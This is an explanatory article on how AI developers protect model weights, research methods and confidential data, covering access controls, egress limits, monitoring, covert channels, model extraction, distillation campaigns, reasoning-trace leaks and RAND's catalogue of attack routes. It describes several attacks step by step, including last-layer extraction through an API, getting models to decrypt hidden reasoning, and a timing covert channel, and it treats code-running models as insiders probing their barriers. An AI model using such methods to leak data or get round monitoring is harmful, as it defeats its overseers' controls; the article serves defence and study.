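# Gated environments for proprietary AI: keeping model weights, methods and confidential data from leaking

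## What a gated AI environment protects, and how

A gated environment is a computing environment whose operator restricts and records who enters, which software runs, what data leaves, and what people and programs do inside. Artificial intelligence (AI) companies use these environments to protect their most valuable models, research methods and data from competitors, criminals and foreign intelligence services. Much of the equipment is what any careful company would buy, but these assets are difficult to protect because researchers and customers need to use them all day.

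### Weights, insights and confidential data

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it behaves. They are stored in one or more files, and anyone with those files and enough suitable chips can run the model. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte, so stealing weights means copying a lot of data. OpenAI's post *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) explains why weights can't be kept offline permanently, as the master keys that vouch for websites and the "cold wallets" that hold cryptocurrency can. Weights are useful only when decrypted and loaded on machines that serve customers or run experiments, and an attacker who controls those machines may be able to take them.

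Algorithmic insights are the methods and design know-how that make AI systems better. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a 2026 report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues at the policy research organisation RAND, gives examples such as new model architectures, ways of cleaning training data, techniques for improving a model after its main training, and methods that make a finished model cheaper to run. The same insight can exist in code, in a design document, on a slide and in a researcher's head, and each copy can leak in a different way. Some insights take tens of thousands of lines of code to implement, but important ones can fit into a few sentences. The attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, is so compact that experts at RAND's workshop thought a similar idea could leak through an overheard phone call, which limits on network traffic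 would not prevent.

Confidential data includes customers' files, medical records and unpublished documents. Someone can copy this data directly, or a model trained on it can repeat it. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) further trained existing models on 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System. The models got better at diagnosis, but they also reproduced 3,192 pieces of protected health information from the records.

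An outsider may need only basic details about a patient to extract text from their medical notes. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) trained a model on about 378,000 notes from family practices. They then prompted it with roughly what an appointment reminder contains: the patient's name and date of birth, the date of the last visit, the doctor's name and the location of the practice. In 95.9% of attempts, the model reproduced text from that patient's notes word for word. Its output also revealed diagnoses, scoring 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means perfectly separating patients who have a condition from those who don't.

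Those figures need some discounting, because 36% of the repeated text was template wording such as "negative for chest pain", and an attacker who knew only public facts like age and occupation did no better than chance on the diagnoses. The team also trained only on patients with at least one sensitive diagnosis, which is close to the worst case. Still, the safeguards on commercial products do not reliably stop repetition either. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered between 4% and 96% of the same novel from four commercial models of 2025, although most of their experiments, across eleven copyrighted books, yielded 10% of the text or less.

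The three assets overlap. Weights can reveal some of the methods behind them, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note, and a model trained on patient notes holds pieces of those notes. Someone who steals the weights may therefore also get some of the methods and data, and a hospital that guards its database but lets anyone query the model trained on it could still leak patient data.

### Why developers and governments care

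Stealing a model's weights causes a commercial loss, because a rival gets for nothing what the developer paid a great deal to make. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, considers this the smaller part of the damage. A company that serves a model from its own machines can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts, but a thief who runs a copy elsewhere avoids these controls and can train the refusals out of the model. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives the same reason for guarding weights in its report *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). The company worries about people who want help with chemical or biological weapons, and who would need long, repeated sessions that nobody interrupts.

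Governments also see these methods as a strategic asset. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better methods alone halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A state that is short of chips could use stolen methods to make up part of the shortage. A thief can run a stolen model at once, but a stolen method can improve every model its new owner trains from then on, provided the owner has the chips, data and engineers to use it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that it is still disputed whether the spread of such methods does more harm than good overall.

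The specialists and officials whom Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, consulted had fewer doubts about theft as such. They ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets as the most important of all the measures they considered. (Several of the paper's authors work for companies that sell AI security or oversight tools, which the paper discloses.)

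### A researcher's day behind the gate

A complete gate has five parts: identity and permission, restrictions on what code may run, limits on outgoing data, monitoring, and proof that the environment is the one it is supposed to be. Together, OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) and Anthropic's report outline the first four as working practice. For example, a researcher at a developer that uses all five might want to try a new training method on an unreleased model.

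When an employee signs in, software flags the session if anything about it looks unusual. Each employee has only the access their current work requires. To reach the storage that holds the weights, they have to authenticate with a physical security key and file a request with a written reason. A second person has to approve the request, so someone who took over the employee's account would still need that approval. The permission expires automatically after a set time.

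Restrictions on code start with her laptop, which runs only programs on an approved list. This is called binary allowlisting, and it stops much ordinary malware. When she submits her experiment to the computing cluster, automatic rules set the job's privileges on its machine and which networks it can reach. Riskier jobs run inside gVisor, software that adds a layer between the program and the operating system's core. She can't change these rules on her own, because any change to the cluster's configuration needs other people's approval.

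An egress limit restricts where data may be sent from an environment or how much may leave per unit of time. For example, a researcher's script that tries to fetch a software library from a public website will fail if the cluster blocks every outside address that nobody has expressly approved. Limits on volume suit weights especially well. Anthropic points out that weights are so large that a low enough cap on outgoing traffic would make them very hard to steal before someone notices, even for an attacker who has already broken in. In 2025 the company called its own volume limit preliminary. The strictest egress limit is an air gap, the absence of any network connection to the outside. OpenAI considers the term too vague for planning, because people still need some form of access to manage the machines.

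Monitoring runs all day, mostly unnoticed. Security events go to a central log, which software searches for unusual patterns. The environment also contains honeypots, decoys that no honest user has any reason to open. OpenAI deliberately withholds the details of its detection. By August 2026, the company was monitoring its models as well as its staff. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every step of its output and pass suspicious cases to slower, more thorough checks. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes and estimates that the monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors.

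The last part of the gate is the least mature. Remote attestation is a proposed way to check, just before an experiment starts, that the machine about to receive the weights is running the approved software and not a doctored copy that saves them for somebody else. The chip produces a signed statement of what software it is running, and a separate service compares the statement with a list of approved versions. The service releases the key that decrypts the weights only if the software is on the list. In 2024 OpenAI described this for AI chips as a technology just reaching the market, and warned that the equivalent on ordinary processors had had a number of security flaws. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues still ranked hardware protection of this general kind fourth among their priorities in 2026.

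Both companies wrote these accounts themselves, and neither describes a completely closed environment. OpenAI says allowing exceptions is vital in some cases because research needs change quickly, and that other controls should compensate. Anthropic lists "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its unfinished work. If our researcher has a deadline and her library is not on the list, she will probably ask for an exception.

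### Thieves, insiders and the model itself

A gated environment has to keep thieves out, stop insiders from taking protected material out, and prevent the model from acting outside it. These tasks need different defences, and an environment can do one well and another poorly.

Thieves start with no access, so they try stolen passwords, infected laptops, tampered software libraries and office break-ins. Most of the controls a researcher encounters in a day are there to stop them. The protection needed depends on how capable the thief is, so RAND grades protection for weights in security levels, from SL1 against amateurs to SL5 against the most capable states.

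An insider is a person with legitimate access, such as an employee, contractor or visiting evaluator, who misuses it or acts under coercion or deception. Useful controls include a second approver, permissions that expire, logs, and compartmentalisation, which means dividing information so that each person sees only what their own work needs. Strong passwords don't help against someone who already has access. Anthropic says the only insiders its 2025 standard covers are those who neither have nor can request access to the systems that process weights, which excludes, for example, a researcher whose access request has been approved.

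The model is a more unusual case because it works inside the gate by design. Many models now write and run code, so they can probe the barriers around them, and a second human approver is of little use against code that is already running. Thiergart argues that developers should treat such systems as a new type of insider threat. She does not believe that any containment could hold a vastly superhuman system indefinitely, but defends strong containment as a way to gain time. After an incident in the summer of 2026 involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI began to require stronger isolation for any job that executes model-written code. It also arranged its networks so that breaching one barrier should not be enough to reach the internet.

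People use the word "sandbox" for a walled-off system that keeps attackers away from weights, a workspace from which staff cannot remove files, and the place where a model's code runs. In the narrower technical sense, a sandbox is an isolated space in which a program, or a model using tools, runs with limited privileges. A regulatory sandbox, by contrast, is a scheme in which a public authority lets companies try out a product under supervision, often with some rules relaxed. It need not involve any technical isolation.

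### The confinement problem

A program inside a gated environment may be able to leak information even if the barriers stop it from writing to any outside file or sending any message. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) explains why, using the example of a customer who gives confidential data to a program that someone else owns. The confinement problem is how to run such a program so that it cannot pass information to anyone except the customer who called it. The customer can complain if the program gives wrong answers, but he will usually see no sign of a leak. An AI developer is in the same position whenever it runs an outside software library, or code that a model has written, next to its own secrets.

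Lampson lists several ways a program could leak data. It could store the data and return it when the program's owner next calls it, or write the data to a file the owner can read. It could hide a few bits in the bill, which the owner has to see to get paid. The hardest leak to close is what Lampson named a covert channel, a path that carries information though it wasn't designed to.

Two programs that share a processor can pass a secret between them even if they have no permitted way to communicate. The first program holds the secret as ones and zeros. It computes at full speed for a second to send a one and sits idle for a second to send a zero. The second program repeatedly times a small task of its own, recording a one when the task runs slowly and a zero when it runs quickly. This breaks no rule about files or messages. Other work on the machine will blur the signal, but Lampson observed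 that a suitable code gets the message through as long as the first program has any effect on the machine. The electricity a machine draws can carry a secret in the same way, as Shmatikov mentions in his lecture slides, *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*.

At one bit per second, a covert channel can leak a 256-bit encryption key in a little over four minutes, a 500-character description of a research method in about an hour, and a terabyte of weights in about 250,000 years. Faster covert channels exist, but weights still take the longest to leak and keys the shortest. Covert channels are therefore a serious danger to short secrets but, at rates this low, hardly any danger to weights.

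Lampson's remedies show how difficult full protection would be. He thought total isolation, in which the confined program calls no other program, would work but was quite impractical, since even routine use of memory and disks involves the operating system. His alternative was to let the customer fix in advance what the program may put on the bill and how much load it may place on the machine. The operating system then has to enforce that pattern by slowing the program down or generating needless disk activity, which wastes capacity. This also covers only the channels that someone has thought of, and Lampson doubted that there was any rigorous way to find them all in a system of even moderate complexity. For customers who could accept some leakage, he suggested leaving the covert channel open and capping how much it can carry, which is less demanding. Anthropic's ceiling on outgoing traffic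 applies the same reasoning to an ordinary network connection, which has to stay open so that the people inside can work.

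## 2016 to 2026: serving a model through an interface instead of handing it over

The first gate that AI developers adopted widely was an interface. The developer keeps the weights on its own machines and sends customers only the model's answers. Customers type questions into a website or use an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests to the model. An interface does not stop someone from breaking into the servers and copying the weight file. Every answer also reveals some information about the model.

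### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

In 2019 OpenAI worried that people would use its new language model, GPT-2, to write convincing fake news. It had trained the model in several sizes, and at first it published only the smaller ones, which it thought less open to misuse. This became known as a staged release. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, considers model size a very imprecise control, since a smaller model is also worse at harmless tasks. OpenAI also could not control the versions it published, because anyone could download the weights, retrain them and pass them on.

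In 2020, OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights to itself and let approved users query the model through a website and an API. It considered some uses generally safe, such as extracting keywords from a passage, and banned others, such as spam. It judged sensitive uses, such as writing social media posts, case by case. The company could watch what customers asked, block those who broke the rules and change the rules later. Shevlane notes that OpenAI chose this arrangement both for commercial reasons and because it feared mass-produced disinformation.

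### The argument for structured access

Shevlane calls such arrangements structured access, meaning a controlled interaction between a user and an AI system. His argument starts from the fact that a model is both information, a file that people can inspect, copy and share, and a tool that does useful work on the right computer. Publishing the file gives away both. An interface lets people use the tool while the developer keeps the information.

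Shevlane considers withholding part of the information a poor substitute. It works for plain facts, since a state can disclose how many warheads it has and keep other facts secret, but it works badly for know-how, because no amount of disclosure lets people achieve only the good ends. His example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot. Its makers worried about offensive replies, so they published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users got no text unless they found substitute code online, which gave them everything. A developer also can't take back a file it has published, or stop the recipients from sharing it.

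Structured access needs two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. Controls on modification and reproduction stop users from bypassing the use controls, for example by retraining the model until it no longer refuses anything. Shevlane thinks both are possible in principle for software that runs on the user's own computer, but calls that an uphill struggle. If the model runs on the developer's machines, the user has no copy to tamper with.

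Critics could object that this concentrates power in the companies that own the models. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules on access. He adds that publishing a model lets each user use it but gives them no say in how others use it. Wide availability also doesn't always help the weak, since an employee can't use a workplace surveillance system on the boss. These replies weaken the case for publishing everything, but they don't remove the objection, because Shevlane himself says that the interface gives the developer the power and that only a wider system of governance would spread it.

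### Working out the weights from the answers

Model extraction means reconstructing all or part of a model from its outputs. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr et al., 2016) demonstrated it on commercial prediction services, including BigML and Amazon Machine Learning. The services returned a precise confidence value with each prediction, and these values were enough to solve for the weights of a simple model.

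Logistic regression, one of the model types they attacked, multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability *p*. Anyone who sees *p* can recover the total, which equals log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Each query therefore gives one linear equation in the weights and the constant. A model with ten inputs has eleven unknowns, so eleven suitable queries reveal it completely. According to *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017), the team built copies that behaved very much like the originals, and also devised attacks that did not rely on solving equations but needed up to 100 times as many queries.

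This approach was hard to apply to language models because they have billions of weights in many layers, with operations between the layers that no simple equation can undo. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, avoided this problem by attacking only the last layer, where the arithmetic is simple.

A language model writes by scoring every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary on how well it would come next. The last layer is a table of weights, *W*, that turns *h* internal numbers into a longer list of scores, one per token. In LLaMA 7B, an openly available model that the team used as a test case, *h* is 4,096 and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so the score lists can vary in only 4,096 independent ways, whatever the prompt. An attacker who collects score lists for more than *h* different prompts will find that further lists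 are only combinations of the earlier ones, and can learn *h*, the width of the model, from the point at which this happens. A standard decomposition of the collected lists then gives *W* multiplied by an unknown *h* × *h* matrix that the attacker can't remove.

The team knew of no commercial API that returned full score lists. OpenAI's API showed the probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let customers raise or lower any token's score. The team could recover the whole list by raising four tokens at a time into the top five and comparing them with a fifth.

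With OpenAI's permission, researchers extracted the last layer of two small models, ada and babbage, for about $4 and $12. They also found the exact width of two versions of GPT-3.5 for $200 and $800. They estimated that extracting the full last layer of those two versions would cost $2,000 and $8,000, but did not do so, to protect the weights.

The rest of each model stayed secret. In LLaMA 7B, the last layer holds about 131 million of roughly 7 billion weights, or about 2%. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extract more, and no immediate practical use for what they had taken. OpenAI and Google nonetheless changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. The paper suggested, among other defenses, refusing requests that both adjust scores and ask for probabilities, because combining the two made the attack ten times cheaper. The attack was specific to the APIs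 of early 2024, but it showed that a minor convenience for customers could expose some of a model's weights.

### Copying abilities without copying weights

Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, avoids the mathematical obstacle. The copier sends many prompts to the stronger model, called the teacher, and saves its answers. The copier then trains its own model, the student, to give similar answers to the same prompts. The student has its own weights and can differ from the teacher in size and design. The copier can do all this without seeing the teacher's weights, using only its answers on the tasks that matter.

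Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, and even a small amount of data can be useful. Mediafax's *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT*, which reports on a Reuters investigation, describes a 2024 study at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples and trained a Chinese model on them. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' outputs to build competing models.

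A student model trained on a teacher model's answers can gain the teacher's abilities without its safeguards. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, gives the example of a student that trains on harmless coding answers and may pick up skills that are also useful for attacking computers. Some safeguards, such as account checks and request filters, are outside the teacher model, so the student cannot learn them from the teacher's answers.

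### The campaigns that Anthropic and OpenAI described

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of copying Claude through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers so that it could use the grades to train its own models. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

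Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers that run large networks of fake accounts. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of ordinary customers. Anthropic says it traced the campaigns through IP addresses, request metadata and signs of the infrastructure they used, and that in some cases industry partners had seen the same actors. In Moonshot's case, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff.

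Anthropic reported larger numbers in September, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), it now blamed seven Chinese laboratories and attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. It also accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of passing their own customers' live conversations to Claude and training on the replies. Some of those conversations contained sensitive information, which may have gone to another company without the customers' knowledge.

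OpenAI made its own accusation on 30 September. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, OpenAI counted 16,000 attempts by more than 4,000 users to extract its models' hidden reasoning on 24 and 25 July. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* adds that OpenAI found related activity among more than 15,000 users. OpenAI tied a core group to people associated with Moonshot, but did not know whether one organisation was behind all the activity. It did not say how many attempts succeeded.

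The companies drew these figures from their own logs, which outsiders can't inspect, and they are accusing competitors. The US government supports the general charge. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* describes a joint advisory in which the three agencies named six companies and traced DeepSeek's activity back to at least late 2024.

### How hidden reasoning leaked

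Many recent models write out intermediate steps before answering, including ideas they try and abandon. These reasoning traces are richer training data than the final answers, so providers hide them and show at most a summary. Providers still send the full trace to the customer's computer in encrypted form, and the customer's software sends it back with the next request so that the provider doesn't have to store it.

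The provider's models can read the encrypted trace that the customer can't. In a paper dated August 2026, researchers reported that they had given traces from the best models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to weaker models from the same companies, which wrote the traces out in plain text. The researchers ran the test in early July and told the providers, which then blocked the method.

Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers* reports that after OpenAI's repair, Xint, a security company, found another route through a feature that compresses long conversations. OpenAI fixed it on 23 October and paid Xint $6,000. Xint argued that the flaw could have allowed large-scale copying, though it did not report training a model on what it recovered. In both cases the encryption worked, but a model that had access to the trace output it to someone who should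 not have seen it.

### Defences, and what they cost

Identity checks are the first defence. Anthropic tightened them for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that people most often abused to open fake accounts. In 2022 Shevlane suggested limiting how much each account may ask, but users can easily evade such limits by opening more accounts. Anthropic's February figures average about 670 exchanges per account, which a programmer using the model daily could also reach. Providers therefore look for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, synchronised timing and thousands of variations on one prompt.

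In the autumn of 2026 both companies tightened their protection of reasoning traces. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* reports that Anthropic stopped its older, less protected models from reading traces made by recent ones. For one model, it also restricted each trace to the organisation that made the original request. New customers of two other models cannot edit certain earlier parts of a conversation, because Anthropic found that such edits could make Claude print its hidden reasoning. Two classifiers, programs trained to recognise extraction attempts, also check requests.

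Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports a resulting fall in harvested data of around 90 to 99%, based on what it calls early evidence. That figure covers only data taken from Anthropic's own platform, and the copiers may have gone to other providers. OpenAI reported that, in an internal test, automated attackers trying to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. Xint's discovery is a reason for caution about such figures, because a test can only include attacks its designers thought of.

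The safeguards also burden honest customers. Anthropic says its classifiers wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests, which could still be nearly 1,000 in every million. Since 24 September it has also charged for some of the requests it blocks, to make repeated attempts expensive. Some customers had to adapt their software to the new rules on traces. Anthropic says it also turned away business amounting to trillions of tokens.

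All these measures are limited because a useful answer is also training data, and a provider can't hide its answers and still have a product to sell. OpenAI tested how much hiding the reasoning helps by training two copies of the same student model on a teacher model's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One student saw the exact reasoning, and the other saw only what a customer sees, including summaries of the reasoning. OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that the student with the exact reasoning usually did better at first. After a further round of training, it did better only when both students could use the most computing power tested, and the other student did better when they had less. OpenAI still concludes that hiding reasoning can limit the transfer of dangerous skills.

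### How much distillation explains

Anthropic claims that the rapid progress of the Chinese laboratories depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. It supports American limits on chip exports and uses this claim to defend them, arguing that if rivals advance by copying, their progress does not show that the limits have failed. Officials in Washington also think that copying did much to narrow the gap. Mediafax reports that sources in the Chinese industry also credit better algorithms and model designs. It adds that Chinese officials call distillation an ordinary technique but say they would act on proven theft.

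Moonshot denied in July that its Kimi K3 model came from distillation, and the dates of OpenAI's campaign don't disprove this. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* gives K3's release date as 16 July, eight days before the surge in requests, so most of that traffic came too late to help train the released model. The researchers who got weaker models to write out hidden reasoning also looked for signs of it in other companies' models, by giving those models the first few words of a captured trace and letting them continue. The Indian Express' *Can an AI model’s ‘reasoning’ be extracted?* reports that K3's continuations were strikingly similar to the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol on certain prompts, while a DeepSeek model showed no such similarity to Claude. The researchers cautioned that this "cannot causally establish distillation".

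In October, unnamed people with direct knowledge of the matter made a more direct claim. The Indian Express' *DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra to train latest models* relays a report by the news site The Information that both companies had relied heavily on Astra's outputs for models they released that month. If that is right, the copying continued after OpenAI had shut down the July campaign.

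The evidence makes it likely that Chinese companies trained on American models' outputs, but it doesn't show how much they gained. The number of exchanges is a poor guide to the gain, since the Shanghai researchers thought 5,000 answers were worth training on, while Anthropic attributes 151 million exchanges to Alibaba. Measuring the gain would require comparing the same model trained with and without the American models' answers, and only the accused companies have what they need to do that.

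## 2022 to 2024: the first leaks and RAND's catalogue of attacks

An interface keeps the weights on the developer's own machines, but developers have sometimes given complete copies to outsiders they trusted. Two of these copies leaked onto the open internet, one of a Meta model in 2023 and one of a Mistral model in 2024. An intruder also got into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023. By then, RAND was cataloguing ways to steal a model's weights and working out how much protection was needed against each kind of thief.

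### LLaMA: an application form and a licence

In late February, Meta (2023) announced LLaMA, a family of language models for researchers. People at universities, public bodies, civil society groups and industry laboratories could apply for copies of the weights, which Meta granted case by case under a licence for noncommercial research. The models had 7, 13, 33 or 65 billion weights, and they matched or beat much larger models such as GPT-3 on standard tests.

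Meta's gate therefore controlled who received the files. After that, Meta relied on the recipients to obey a licence that could forbid copying but not prevent it.

Within days, someone posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The link led to a torrent, in which everyone who downloads a file also passes pieces of it to others, so there is no central copy to delete. According to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, someone proposed adding the link to Meta's own page on the code-sharing site GitHub. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* described the leak as the first time a major technology company's proprietary model had leaked to the public.

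Meta acknowledged that some people had tried to get around the approval process, but defended its release strategy as balancing responsibility and openness. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told CyberScoop that Meta had ended up "in the worst place of all". Most of the public still had no convenient access to the model, while any malicious person could find it and get it.

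In a June 2023 letter (U.S. Senate, 2023), Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley told Meta that it should have expected the leak, given the "seemingly minimal protections" around the release. They also wrote that LLaMA, when asked, produced a note from someone pretending to be the reader's son and in need of money, a request that ChatGPT refused.

The senators asked whether Meta had considered offering an API or letting researchers run the model in a restricted sandbox on Meta's machines. Either option would have let Meta cut off a researcher who broke the rules. The senators conceded that outsiders who hold the full model can do research and testing that closed systems make difficult.

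### Mistral: a trusted customer

On or about 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" put the files of an unknown model on Hugging Face, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. The model used the same prompt format as those of Mistral, a French AI company, and came close to GPT-4 on one test. Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that the model was Mistral's. According to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model nearing GPT-4*, he blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. Mistral had built the model on Meta's Llama 2 to start work quickly with a few selected customers.

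The leaked copy carried a watermark and was quantised, meaning its weights were rounded so that the model could run on weaker computers. Neither feature stopped the leak from spreading. A watermark can help a company work out whose copy leaked, but only afterwards, and another user soon published a good version without the quantisation.

Mensch left a comment suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution" rather than asking Hugging Face to take the files down. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported no sign that the company planned to have them removed. Mensch described the model as an old one that Mistral had distributed "quite openly", so the company may have felt it had little left to protect.

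### OpenAI: messages that the whole company could read

In 2023, an outsider hacked into OpenAI and obtained details about GPT-4, according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express. No one has reported that the hacker took the model itself. OpenAI says the hacker reached only company-wide channels on Slack, a workplace messaging service.

How reassuring that is depends on what staff wrote there. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that the company had kept much of its research documentation on Slack and GitHub. They also said most of its code was in a single repository, where anyone with access could see the technical details of projects unrelated to their own work. The company login protected all this, but there were few internal barriers for anyone who had logged in. Since an important method can be described in a few sentences, an intruder who could read a widely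 used channel might not need access to anything else.

OpenAI replies that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository contains no weights. Both accounts can be true, because a company can guard its weights well and still discuss its methods too freely. Some staff worried about this. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at the company, wrote a memo in 2023 titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" and gave it to some board members after the hack.

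### Has anyone stolen a model's weights?

According to the International AI Safety Report, an expert review for governments, no theft of model weights had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025. The leaks of LLaMA and Mistral's model are consistent with this if theft means breaking in and taking the file, because both began with copies that the companies had handed out. The hacker who broke into OpenAI took information about GPT-4 rather than its weights, and a former Google employee, whom a jury convicted in January 2026, took confidential documents. Distillation doesn't count as theft of weights either, and the researchers who extracted the last layers of two OpenAI models had permission.

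The narrow definition is useful for judging how well companies defend their servers, but less so for assessing the risk of misuse, because a leaked model works as well as a stolen one. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND's main study of the subject, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) count at least one irreversible leak of a model that was among the most capable of its time, "and arguably two". They cite LLaMA and the Mistral model.

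A lack of confirmed thefts is also weak evidence that none has happened. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice, and an owner who does notice may not disclose it. Nevo and colleagues write that intrusions by the most capable groups usually go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security specialists they interviewed said the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public.

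If someone puts the chance that a state has stolen a leading model's weights at 30%, and thinks that only one such theft in ten would have come to light by now, hearing of none should lower the estimate only to about 28%. The lack of reports is stronger evidence against theft by amateurs and activists, who would be more likely to publish or boast about what they took. Weight files are also so large that they are harder to take unnoticed.

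The statement of December 2025 still appears to hold in late 2026, despite the breaches that became public that year. In July, three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees, and from there reached internal systems including the shared code repository. In late October, a start-up called Cathedral Systems said it had hacked into Anthropic and gained access to Slack channels where staff discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said the data included some business contacts and basic user records. The Indian Express reports no stolen weights in either case, though the public record rests largely on what the affected companies have chosen to disclose.

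### RAND's 38 routes to the weights

With so few public cases to study, Nevo and colleagues drew on attacks against other targets. Their May 2024 report covers only the theft, copying or imitation of weights. It leaves out training data, sabotage and model designs. They consider designs harder to keep secret than weights because a design is small and many engineers need to know it.

Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training it, which was reportedly nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief still has to pay to run the model, but for a large model that cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens. In 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo says the real saving is probably much larger, because training figures leave out talent and infrastructure.

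The team identified 38 attack vectors, distinct routes that would bring a thief closer to the weights, and grouped them into nine categories. They included a route if they found evidence that someone had used it successfully against a real system. They also included routes that most of the experts who commented judged new but likely, and a few that several experts vouched for without public evidence. The examples below come from RAND's (2024) appendix of real attacks, except the last, which describes a route rather than a past case.

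| Category | Routes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | A flaw in iMessage let clients of the spyware maker NSO Group infect iPhones without their owners' knowledge |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | In 2022 an attacker tricked his way into Uber, including past its second login check |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | The SolarWinds hackers forged login tokens for Microsoft's cloud |
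| Bypassing the security system | 3 | In 2023 Microsoft exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data through an access token that allowed too much |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Prompts led MathGPT, an application built on GPT-3, to write code that opened up its own internal settings |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Over 15 years, 17 families of malware used USB devices to reach air-gapped networks |
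| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Attackers posing as overnight janitors installed keystroke recorders at a bank in London |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Hackers entered the network of the retailer Target through its heating and ventilation supplier |
| Human intelligence | 5 | A spy applies for a job at the company |

Most of these routes have nothing to do with AI. Two of the five AI-specific routes are mainly ordinary software attacks on the programs used to build and run models. RAND considers those programs less secure than what most software engineers are used to, because the field moves quickly and relies on a lot of unaudited code. The other three AI-specific routes are model extraction, distillation and prompts that trigger code.

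A developer can't make up for a weakness in one category with strength in another. Excellent encryption doesn't help if a researcher has left a forgotten copy of the weights on a less secure machine, and careful hiring doesn't help against a tampered cable. (A USB cable with a hidden chip that gives an attacker remote control of a computer cost $180 at the time.)

### Who could use them

The study sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. Each class can do everything the classes below it can, and each has a matching security level.

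| Class | Size of one operation | Typical attackers | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled staff | SL3 |
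| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | Many intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | The top priorities of the most capable states | SL5 |

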